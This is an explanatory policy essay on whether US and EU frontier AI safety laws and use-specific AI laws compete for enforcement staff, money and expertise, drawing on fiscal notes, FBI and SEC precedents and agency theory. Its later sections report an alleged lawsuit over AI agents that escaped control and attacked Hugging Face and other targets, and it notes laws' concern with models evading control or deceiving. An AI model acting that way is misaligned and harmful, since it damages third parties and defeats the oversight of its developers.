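# Do frontier safety laws and application-level AI laws compete for enforcement capacity?

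## Two kinds of AI law and what it takes to enforce them

Legislators in the United States and Europe have written two kinds of AI law. A frontier safety law aims to reduce catastrophic risk by placing duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. An application-level AI law governs AI in a particular use, such as hiring, lending, insurance, health care or companion chatbots. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) reported that some American states were considering bills on frontier models, while others concentrated on chatbots, mental health treatment or automated decisions.

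Both kinds of law depend on public bodies with limited budgets to enforce them. In the American states, the attorney general does much of this work, suing on the state's behalf, and the same office also handles consumer fraud and many other matters. A legislature that passes a frontier safety law may therefore add to the workload of the people who enforce the rules on hiring software, or it may fund a separate team. Which of these happens depends partly on what enforcing each kind of law involves.

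### Frontier safety laws: reading documents from a few companies

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first American frontier safety law, California's SB 53, in September 2025. Many states had AI bills by then, but only a few addressed catastrophic risk, as Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025).

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in the online archive AGORA, sets two thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply to these large developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that there are about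 five to eight of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

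A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, responds to any it finds, secures unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) and manages risks from its own internal use of its models. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a short report with each new model. It must also notify the Office of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and run up to $1 million per violation.

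Officials' work is therefore mostly reading. The Office of Emergency Services reviews each incident report developers file, protects the confidential summaries and, from January 2027, writes an annual anonymized report on what it has reviewed. The attorney general writes a similar annual report on whistleblower disclosures. These tasks recur whether or not any company breaks the law. Incident reports should be few because, as Singer and Phillips-Robins point out, the bar for reporting is high: death, bodily injury, actual catastrophic harm, or deceptive behavior by a model that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

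A developer's failure to publish a framework is easy to prove, because anyone can check its website. Proving that a large developer broke the law by departing from its own framework can be very hard, because the attorney general has to find out what the company did with a particular model and compare it with what the company promised. SB 53 does not require an outside audit that would provide this evidence. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, although they must keep the unredacted information for five years. Employees who work on safety are protected from retaliation if they report to the attorney general, and their accounts may be the best lead available. Even then, a consumer-protection lawyer would probably need help from someone who understands how companies test models for dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

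The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follow the same design as California's law. They use its computing threshold, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk, and both require frameworks, model reports and incident reports. The comparison chart in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows how they differ from California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and large developers must register with a state agency. Only Illinois requires an annual audit by an independent third party.

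### Application-level laws: finding violations among many users

Colorado's SB 26-189 is an application-level law. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, and it replaced a broader 2024 statute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The act covers "automated decision-making technology", software that uses personal information to score, rank, predict or otherwise help decide something about a person. It applies when the software materially influences a decision about education, employment, real estate, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services.

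Most of the duties listed in Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) fall on the deployer, the business or public body that uses the system. The deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it, and to explain the person's right to request their data and a meaningful human review. Both deployers and developers must keep compliance records for at least three years.

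When a rejected job applicant in Colorado complains that software screened her out, the attorney general's staff must first establish that the employer used a covered tool. They must then show that the tool materially influenced the decision, meaning that its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. Next they check whether the employer gave the required notice and explanation. Until 2030, they must usually send the employer a notice and wait 60 days for it to fix the problem before suing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* summary. They can skip the wait if they can show the violation was knowing or repeated. An employer that fixes the problem in time escapes civil penalties, though the attorney general may still ask a court for an order against future violations. Civil penalties are otherwise at most $20,000 per violation,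 and the act gives the applicant no new right to sue on her own.

Violations can also be hard to detect. An employer that breaks the law by never giving notice also keeps applicants from learning the fact that would prompt them to complain. An office that waits for complaints will therefore tend to hear about deployers whose disclosures were inadequate and miss those that disclosed nothing.

The number of potential defendants is also much larger. Colorado's act has no exemption for small organizations and extends to nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), so it could easily reach thousands of employers, lenders, landlords and clinics. California's rules on automated decisions are narrower. They apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law already covers, such as those with annual revenue above roughly $28 million or those that handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers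 or households. They also cover only systems that substantially replace human judgment.

The two kinds of law differ in the harm that legislators had in mind. Frontier safety laws address mass casualties and enormous damage, while application-level laws address unfair or unsafe treatment of individuals in a particular setting. The laws divide less neatly by whom they regulate. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, contrasted SB 53's focus on model developers with other laws' focus on deployers. That is broadly right, but Colorado's act also requires developers of decision-making tools to document known risks and limitations. Enforcing either kind of law can involve reading company reports. Under Colorado's separate Chatbot Safety Act, operators will file annual reports with the attorney general, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making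 Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page.

### What enforcement capacity consists of

Enforcement capacity is the staff, money, expertise and legal powers an authority can use to detect violations and act on them. It also includes the attention of senior officials, because an attorney general or agency head decides which investigations go forward and which funding requests reach the legislature.

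Some of these resources serve only one purpose at a time. An investigator cannot review a developer's incident report while interviewing a landlord about tenant-screening software. Money spent on one salary cannot fund another post. An attorney general who is preparing to testify about frontier models has less time to approve a lending case.

Legal powers are different. Using one takes staff time, but the power remains intact for the next case. Colorado's attorney general will enforce the automated-decision law through the state's existing Consumer Protection Act, which the office also uses against other deceptive business practices. But some powers are confined to a single law. The New York office that administers the RAISE Act can charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement, but it can't use that power against an employer.

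Enforcement teams can share expertise only in part. A specialist's knowledge can spread through an office by training, written guidance and past case files, and two teams can use it at once, but the specialist's time is limited. If one engineer advises both the frontier team and the consumer-protection team, the two can compete for her time even though they share everything she has written down.

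### General-fund money, earmarked money and fiscal notes

Who can lose money to frontier supervision depends on where the money comes from. Most state agencies draw on the general fund, the state's main pool of tax revenue, and compete with one another for a share. If a legislature spends a million dollars from the general fund on frontier supervision, it has a million less for everything else. The cut may fall on the enforcement of hiring rules, but it may equally fall on roads or schools.

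Earmarked funding is money that officials may spend only on a stated purpose. New York's Department of Financial Services will divide the cost of administering the RAISE Act among large frontier developers, and Illinois's emergency management agency will collect a similar fee. SB 53 has no comparable charge. These fees spare taxpayers the cost of the work they cover, and they can't be used for other work, such as investigating a lender. But separately funded teams may still compete to hire the same few specialists.

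Much of the evidence on funding comes from fiscal notes, which are official estimates of the money and staff a state will need to carry out a bill. In Colorado, nonpartisan legislative staff write them while a bill is pending. The figures show changes from current law, so a zero means analysts expect no new spending, though the agency may still have new work. Similarly, "within existing resources" means the agency gets the task without extra staff. It also matters which fund pays and for how many years.

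These notes count staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time for a year. The note for SB 26-189 gives the Colorado Department of Law (the attorney general's department) 0.4 FTE for one budget year to write rules and consult the public. That is one lawyer working two days a week. Once the rules are finished, the department is to rank complaints under the act alongside its other deceptive-practice complaints, as "available resources" allow.

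A fiscal note is a forecast, and it can change quickly. Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026) records that the estimate for SB 26-189 fell by half after the Department of Law supplied new information. Legislative staff also assumed that developers and deployers would obey the law and that the courts would see very few new cases. If those assumptions prove wrong, the note will have understated the work.

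### Who enforces which law

The table shows the position in December 2026. The European Union put both kinds of rule into one statute, the AI Act. The act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform many tasks, and providers of the most capable models have extra duties for "systemic risk". A high-risk system is AI in a listed sensitive use or in a regulated product. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and coordinates the act. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the model-level rules resemble the American frontier laws in requiring safety frameworks, risk assessment and mitigation, but they cover more models and a wider set of harms than any state law.

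| Jurisdiction | Kind | Main law | Enforcer | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier | SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | January 1, 2026 |
| California | Application | Automated-decision rules under the Consumer Privacy Act | California Privacy Protection Agency; attorney general | January 1, 2027 |
| New York | Frontier | RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | January 1, 2027 |
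| New York | Application | State law on AI companions; New York City law on hiring tools | Attorney general (state); Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (city) | November 5, 2025 (state); July 5, 2023 (city enforcement) |
| Colorado | Frontier | None | None | n/a |
| Colorado | Application | SB 26-189 | Attorney general | January 1, 2027, subject to a court order |
| Illinois | Frontier | SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general sues | January 1, 2027 (registration and fees); January 1, 2028 (frameworks and audits) |
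| Illinois | Application | Human Rights Act amendment on AI in employment | Department of Human Rights | January 1, 2026 |
| European Union | Frontier | AI Act, general-purpose model rules | AI Office | August 2, 2025 (duties); August 2, 2026 (enforcement powers) |
| European Union | Application | AI Act, high-risk rules | Mainly national authorities | December 2, 2027 (listed uses); August 2, 2028 (regulated products) |

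Of the three state frontier laws, only California's is already in force. New York's date comes from the final version of the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Colorado's date is the least certain guide to when enforcement will begin, because in April 2026 a federal court ordered the attorney general not to start enforcing the state's AI statute, or any amendment to it, until he had finished writing rules and the court had ruled in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. The rules were still in draft in late October.

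### What would count as competition

The two kinds of law compete if officials enforce one less because of work on the other. This effect is called crowding out.

That description fits only if three conditions hold. Both laws must draw on a resource that can serve only one purpose at a time, such as the same lawyers or the same budget line. Enforcement of one law must fall, or stay below the level it would otherwise have reached. Work on the other law must be the reason. The last condition is the hardest to establish because it depends on what an office would have done if the other law had never passed. Persuasive evidence might be a staffing record that shows investigators moving from hiring cases to frontier filings, or a budget request that an agency cut to make room for a frontier team. A fall in automated-decision cases after a frontier law took effect would also be strong evidence if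 similar states without such a law saw no fall.

Case counts can mislead in both directions about whether frontier laws take enforcement capacity from application-level laws. Enforcement of a hiring law might rise from year to year and still suffer from crowding out, if it would have risen faster without the frontier work. A thinly staffed office hasn't necessarily lost people to another law, though the more common temptation is to assume it has. The office may have been short of staff before anyone drafted a frontier bill, budget cuts may have hit both programs at once, or legislators may have expected little work and provided little funding.

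Colorado is a useful check because it has no frontier safety law to compete for enforcement capacity. Its attorney general has told businesses that enforcement will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjust to the new rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) criticized this policy on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce as too vague to plan around. If the state brings few cases in early 2027, the attorney general's policy, the 60-day period for fixing violations and the xAI lawsuit could each help explain why.

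## The case that the two kinds of law compete

If one office enforces both kinds of law, investigating a large AI developer may take staff time away from complaints about hiring or lending software. A large number of those complaints may also leave nobody free to supervise the developer. Several writers have argued parts of this case, but most wrote about attention and resources in general, so further argument is needed to show that the same applies to enforcement staff.

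### Who has argued that they compete

Among critics of the focus on catastrophe, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini comes closest to claiming that the two kinds of law compete. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023), she wrote that putting hypothetical existential harms ahead of existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Richards and colleagues warned in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from more pressing risks such as mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction* (2023), Hanna and Bender wanted policy to rest on solid research, which they thought would keep attention on not using AI to hurt people. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group with a milder view, takes long-term risks seriously but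 objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives while highly capable models already need governing.

The 2023 pieces appeared two years before California passed the first American frontier law, so they criticized a public debate rather than a law. Experiments on public concern can test whether such a debate draws attention away from present harms, but that shift weakens enforcement only if it also changes budgets or staff assignments, for example by moving the attorney general's consumer lawyers to other work.

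Some supporters of frontier regulation worry that regulators will take on more than they can handle. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed rules for companies that spend very large sums on AI research, for example more than $1 billion a year. They opposed thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model, partly because more and more models will cross any fixed line. Covering that many models, they wrote, "could divert regulators' attention and resources" from the most concerning risks. They were warning about an over-broad frontier law, and they criticized laws on uses separately, mainly for the burden on businesses that adopt AI. But the same worry easily extends to laws on uses, because a law on automated decisions that covers thousands of employers and landlords applies to far more organizations than any computing threshold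 would.

Governor Newsom favored attention to how AI is used when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California frontier bill, in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, helped make critical decisions or used sensitive data. He pointed to more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days. His complaint was about which facts should trigger regulation, and he did not mention enforcement staff. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and a year later he signed SB 53, which also targets the largest models regardless of how people use them.

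### A fixed staff

The simplest reason to expect competition is that a new law adds work but may not add staff to do it. An early version of California's SB 53 would have sent developers' incident reports to the attorney general. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025), the state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight new positions in its Consumer Protection Section and said it could not absorb the cost. The final law sends those reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead.

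How much the two kinds of law compete depends on money, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attorney general has ten investigators who each work 1,600 hours a year, and a complaint about hiring or lending software takes 200 hours to investigate. The office has 16,000 hours a year, enough for 80 complaints. Then a large developer appears to have departed from its published safety framework, and finding out whether it did takes 6,000 hours, as much time as 30 complaints.

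| Invented scenario | Staff hours | Hours on the frontier case | Complaints the office can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier case | 16,000 | 0 | 80 |
| Frontier case, no new staff | 16,000 | 6,000 | 50 |
| Frontier case, four new staff | 22,400 | 6,000 | 82 |
| Frontier case runs long, four new staff | 22,400 | 10,000 | 62 |

Without new money, 30 complaints go uninvestigated. If the legislature pays for four more investigators when it passes the frontier law, they add 6,400 hours, slightly more than the case uses (the office needs 3.75 new investigators to cover it). The office can then handle 82 complaints, provided the new staff are allowed to spend their spare 400 hours on complaints. If an earmarked fee on developers pays their salaries and bars them from that work, the office handles 80, as it did before. As the last row of the table shows, funding protects complainants only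 if legislators have correctly guessed the size of the frontier work.

Conversely, if the ten investigators had to finish all 80 complaints first, they would have no hours left for the developer.

### Urgent incidents and compulsory complaints

Urgent investigations can take staff away from other cases. If one of SB 53's 24-hour alerts leads to an investigation by the attorney general, a manager must find investigators for it that day. The easiest to reassign are those working on complaints with no deadline, because the people who complained won't know that work has stopped. The reassigned investigators may then be unavailable for months if the investigation leads to a lawsuit.

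The FBI made a much larger shift of this kind after September 11, 2001. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), the number of field agents working on ordinary crime fell from 6,664 in fiscal year 2000 to 4,474 in 2004. New criminal cases fell by 45 percent, from 62,782 to 34,451. FBI leaders had planned only about half of the fall in agents. Much of the rest happened because managers refused to leave any terrorism lead unaddressed or any counterterrorism squad understaffed. They left the vacancies in criminal squads instead, and when a counterterrorism agent left on a temporary assignment, an agent from a criminal squad normally filled in.

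GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in *FBI Transformation* (2004) that the FBI kept moving agents out of drug, white-collar and violent crime work even though it had received additional funds to hire in its priority areas. The bureau had slightly more funded field agents in 2004 than in 2000. The equivalent in the invented example would be the frontier case taking all four new investigators and several of the original ten.

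These totals can't establish that terrorism work caused the whole decline, since other things changed after 2001. *The Effectiveness of White‐Collar Crime Enforcement* (Nguyen, 2021) addresses this problem by comparing FBI field offices, using differences in local Muslim populations as part of the design. Offices that moved more of their effort from white-collar crime to counterterrorism had a significantly larger drop in white-collar referrals. Wire fraud, illegal insider trading and fraud within financial institutions also rose more in the areas those offices covered. A nationwide trend would not easily explain this pattern, so it is strong evidence that urgent work can crowd out routine enforcement and that offenders respond to weaker enforcement.

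Whether total enforcement fell is less clear, because other agencies can step in. GAO found that between fiscal years 2001 and 2003, referrals to federal prosecutors from all agencies fell by about 6 percent for white-collar crime and rose by about 29 percent for violent crime. It called the overall effect inconclusive and warned that these were short-term figures. Similarly, if an attorney general sets aside a lending complaint, a banking regulator may still pursue it. September 11 was also an extreme shock, and a typical AI incident report would probably occupy a few investigators rather than a third of the workforce.

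Complaints can displace larger inquiries when officials must answer every complaint. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), places that duty on national data protection authorities. For *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 70 representatives of these authorities across all 27 member states. Many authorities put complaints ahead of their other tasks because they lacked staff, and some interviewees said they could not open investigations on their own initiative. Although the interviews record officials' perceptions and do not measure how many investigations were lost, officials in many countries described the same problem.

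Frontier supervision would be vulnerable to this kind of pressure because much of it depends on officials starting inquiries themselves. A rejected job applicant has a reason to complain about screening software, but few people outside a developer can tell when the developer has skipped a safety test. Unless an employee reports the skipped test, officials have to discover it themselves. The danger is smaller where officials can choose which complaints to pursue, as Colorado's attorney general can.

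### Scarce specialists

A legislature can fund a position that an enforcement office is then unable to fill. Suppose an attorney general's office has only one engineer who can examine AI systems. Its lawyers need her to judge whether a frontier developer tested its model as promised, and also to work out whether a software score affected a lender's decision. If the frontier case is more urgent, the lending case gets less of her time, but a long series of lending cases could also keep her from reading developers' safety reports.

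European privacy authorities have had this difficulty for years. Several officials whom FRA interviewed said they struggled to recruit people with the right legal and technical skills, particularly because private companies compete for them. Some also said that civil service competitions tend to attract generalists who need training on the job, which slows the work and lowers its quality. The European Commission's AI Office has also had trouble hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect technical competence to remain scarce among officials who deal with frontier AI "even if money were no object".

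An office can also weaken its work on one kind of case by shifting its best people to another, and a count of its investigators would not show the loss. Local police and prosecutors told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that the FBI tended to assign experienced agents to counterterrorism and less experienced ones to criminal cases, and FBI field managers generally confirmed this.

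The two kinds of AI law compete only for specialists who can work on both, such as engineers who know how to examine many kinds of AI system. They don't compete for experts in biological weapons, who can do little for a rejected tenant, or for experts in employment statistics, who can do little with a test for weapons knowledge.

### Prominent cases

Most state attorneys general are elected, and a lawsuit against a famous AI company brings far more publicity than one against a regional landlord. If both cases would take the same number of hours, an attorney general has a political reason to choose the famous defendant even when the landlord has harmed more people. Once she has announced the case, dropping it is embarrassing, so her staff may keep working on it even after the evidence turns out to be weak.

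The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seems to have behaved somewhat like this during a scandal over stock options. Companies had backdated executives' options to days when the share price was low, which made the options more valuable. Choi, Wiechman and Pritchard (2013), in *Scandal Enforcement at the SEC*, found that the agency shifted its investigations toward backdating and away from other accounting problems. The abstract of an earlier draft, which Ribstein (2011) reproduced in *Illinois Corporate Colloquium*, linked this shift to rising media scrutiny.

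The later backdating investigations also looked less worthwhile. Share prices fell less when companies disclosed them, more of them ended without monetary penalties, and the accounting errors became smaller relative to others the SEC examined. Choi and colleagues could not directly test whether the agency had given up more serious cases to pursue these, but they thought the evidence strongly suggested that it had.

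Agencies can reassign investigators when political priorities change, even without a scandal. In 2025, FBI field offices told agents to spend about a third of their time on immigration enforcement and to give white-collar cases a lower priority, according to four anonymous sources in a Reuters report relayed by Security Management's *FBI to Spend Less Time on White Collar Crime*.

It is less clear that prominence would favor frontier cases. Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, predicted that a short-staffed attorney general might pursue the smallest AI labs, because a large one can afford excellent lawyers and a failed case would waste scarce resources. The same caution could lead an attorney general to avoid frontier cases and sue an employer that plainly failed to give notice. This is a real possibility in California, where SB 53's penalties apply only to large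 developers, so the attorney general has no smaller lab to sue under it. Some application-level cases are also prominent. A lawsuit over a companion chatbot and the death of a child could attract as much coverage as any dispute about a safety framework.

Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, replied to Frazier that all regulators have limited resources and may choose their cases badly, so the objection would count against any law. That is a good answer to someone who opposes the RAISE Act on these grounds, but it does not help an office that already enforces two laws and must decide which case to drop.

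### How agencies with several goals choose among them

Researchers have studied that choice in many kinds of agencies. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) builds on a model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which a worker has several tasks and earns rewards for measured results. Two tasks are substitutes if more effort on one makes success at the other harder, and complements if it makes success easier. When tasks are substitutes, the worker favors those the employer can measure accurately, because effort on them reliably earns a reward.

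Biber treated a government agency as the worker and the legislature as the employer. The legislature can reward an agency with a larger budget or summon its head to an unpleasant hearing. He predicted that agencies will neglect goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen even when officials share the legislature's aims and no industry has captured the agency. His main example was the US Forest Service, which some observers accuse of putting timber production ahead of its other duties.

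The theory gives some reason to fear that enforcers will neglect frontier supervision. An attorney general can report how many complaints her office resolved and how much money it recovered, but she can't count the catastrophes it prevented. Yet some work under frontier laws is easy to count, such as reviewing incident reports, and some violations of application-level laws never appear in any total, such as an employer's failure to tell applicants about its software. Under both kinds of law, the work most at risk is therefore the search for violations that nobody has reported.

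*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) found that, in a broad set of US federal agencies, those with more programs performed worse. Part of the explanation was that agencies with many programs were more likely to have to support and restrain the same target, as when one body both promotes an industry and polices it, and their staff were less certain which goals came first. An attorney general who enforces both kinds of AI law mainly restrains companies under each, so this conflict should be weaker. The results therefore support the competition argument less than the finding about program numbers might suggest.

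The usual remedies have drawbacks too. Carrigan warned that ranking some goals above others can lead an agency to neglect the rest, and that separating conflicting missions within an organization can make it harder to coordinate them. For example, if an attorney general created a separate team to keep frontier cases from taking up her complaint investigators' time, both teams might examine the same company's software without knowing about each other's work.

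## The case that they do not compete, or help each other

People who doubt that the two kinds of law compete give three reasons. Some think that different agencies enforce them and that there are too few frontier developers to cause much conflict (the separation view). Others expect work on one kind of law to produce evidence and skills that help enforce the other (mutual support). Others think the same lack of money and the same opponents hold back both kinds (common cause). One person can hold all three views, but each implies a different outcome when a state passes a frontier law.

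### Separation

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), a paper on laws that use computing power to decide which models to cover, comes closest to stating the view that the two kinds of law do not compete. It describes frontier rules as a layer on top of narrower rules for areas such as housing and consumer protection. The frontier layer deals with harms that only the most powerful models can cause, so the other regulators can concentrate on what they know best. Legislators also limit the cost of frontier rules by aiming them at a few large companies.

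New York and Illinois partly fit this description, because different agencies there handle developers' filings and the rules on AI in hiring. If only five to eight companies have the main duties under a frontier law, there should be few serious cases in most years.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, enforces both kinds of law, and his department has suggested that it can manage both. In September 2026 it served a subpoena on OpenAI over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says the investigation continues alongside broader monitoring of the AI industry's compliance with state law. This is weak evidence, because an attorney general would be unlikely to announce that a prominent case had forced staff to drop others.

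If the separation view is right, the number of hiring, lending and chatbot cases should follow much the same trend before and after a frontier law takes effect, and staffing records should show few transfers to frontier work.

But a single developer can create a lot of work. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that there were similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government health databases. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A lawsuit on this scale could occupy a team of lawyers for years. Separate agencies would not remove that burden, because the attorney general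 brings any lawsuit under the frontier law in New York and Illinois, as in California.

Agencies that share no lawyers may still draw on the same general fund. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 468 (Becker)* (2025) covers a California bill on how businesses that use high-risk AI protect personal information. The state's Department of Justice expected enforcement to cost up to $600,000 a year, partly from the general fund. Such a bill would compete for money with any frontier work that the general fund pays for, but not with supervision that developers pay for.

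### Mutual support

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024), the law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin saw little reason to think that addressing one category of AI risk would impede work on another. Their example was red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The same exercise can show whether a model produces toxic output, how easily users can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. They also expected concern about catastrophe to bring money and political momentum to AI regulation generally.

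They argued for broad regulation that covers a model from design to use, but the state laws are narrower. A developer can satisfy SB 53 with tests for catastrophic capabilities alone, so it may learn nothing about toxic output or bias from the red teaming the law requires.

Shared expertise is a more promising form of mutual support. In Consumer Federation of America's *SB 69 Letter of Support* (2025), consumer, labor and technology-equity groups argued that officials can't enforce discrimination law against AI systems until they know how the systems work, what evidence to collect and how to prove discrimination. The groups wanted California's attorney general to hire technologists for this purpose. A technologist who learned to examine a developer's test records in a frontier case could apply that skill to a lender's scoring software.

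Bonta seems to be building this kind of shared team. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's many recent AI laws. In Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), he said his office was adding expertise through a single AI oversight program. He was also investigating sexualized images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, and he criticized chatbots that have sexually explicit conversations with young people or tell them how to commit suicide.

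If the two kinds of law help each other, an office that does frontier work should become better at application-level cases. For example, its complaints against employers and lenders might cite developers' reports, and the same technologists would work on both kinds of case. But shared experts may have too much to do, so if the OpenAI lawsuit fills a technologist's week, nobody examines the lender's software.

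### How a developer's report could help in a hiring case

Suppose a software company builds a résumé-screening tool on a frontier model and sells it to an employer in Colorado. The tool gives an applicant a low score, the employer rejects her, and she complains to the attorney general. Colorado has no frontier law, but SB 53 requires the model's developer to publish a transparency report on its website, where Colorado's investigators can read it for free. They find that the developer forbids using its model in employment decisions without human review.

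Colorado's act requires the software company to document risks and limitations. If the company left out this restriction, the investigators can pursue a possible violation. If it passed the restriction on and the employer let the tool reject people automatically, the investigators can ask the employer why it ignored the warning. They also know to ask the developer for any tests that led it to impose the restriction.

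The report would still be only a small part of the case, because the employer's records contain most of the evidence about how it made the decision and what it told the applicant.

### What frontier reports leave out

SB 53 requires developers to publish little that bears on hiring. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, every frontier developer must state a new model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, as well as the company's website and a way to contact it. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under their safety frameworks. Only the intended uses and restrictions are likely to help a rejected job applicant, and even these may be vague. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted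 that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose.

The EU requires somewhat more. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what providers of general-purpose models must tell companies that build on them. The table compares both sets of requirements with what a hiring investigation would need.

| Useful evidence in a hiring case | SB 53 transparency report | EU information for companies that build on a model |
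|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and restrictions | Required | Required |
| Type and origin of training data | Not required | Required where applicable |
| Tests for bias by race, sex or age | Not required | Not listed |
| How the tool scored this employer's applicants | Not required | Not listed |

A developer may publish more than SB 53 requires, because the law lets it put the required information in a longer model card or system card, a document that describes a model and its test results and may cover bias. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released models, and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. It found that developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, that their reporting on bias was declining, and that outside evaluators covered bias more broadly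 and rigorously. An investigator would therefore often learn more about a model's bias from independent research than from its developer. Reuel and colleagues point out that finished products need tests designed for their own setting, so even independent research on a model might not show how a particular hiring tool behaves.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found a similar problem. Its average score for developers fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were especially secretive about training data and how people used their models after release. Both studies gathered their evidence before SB 53 took effect, but the law doesn't require developers to fill these gaps. When Reuel and colleagues interviewed developers, they found that companies gave social-impact disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped them win customers or comply with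 rules. A law that required bias testing might therefore change what developers publish, but SB 53 doesn't require it.

Developers also have reasons to withhold the facts most useful in someone else's case. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a company may rationally break a weakly enforced disclosure rule if compliance would expose it to larger penalties under copyright or privacy law. The same reasoning would apply to disclosing a test that shows a model ranks women's résumés lower than men's. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers may disclose selectively and suggests outside audits and checks by the platforms that host models. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the safety framework. A developer that exaggerated its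 model's fairness in hiring would not violate that ban, though it might violate consumer-protection law.

Safety statements have proved more useful in other kinds of lawsuit. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that frameworks published under SB 53 create a written record that regulators can use if a company's safety claims turn out to be misleading. California uses OpenAI's public statements this way in its complaint, contrasting the company's assurances of strict control over testing with the escaped agents. The state brought the case under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which apply to all businesses.

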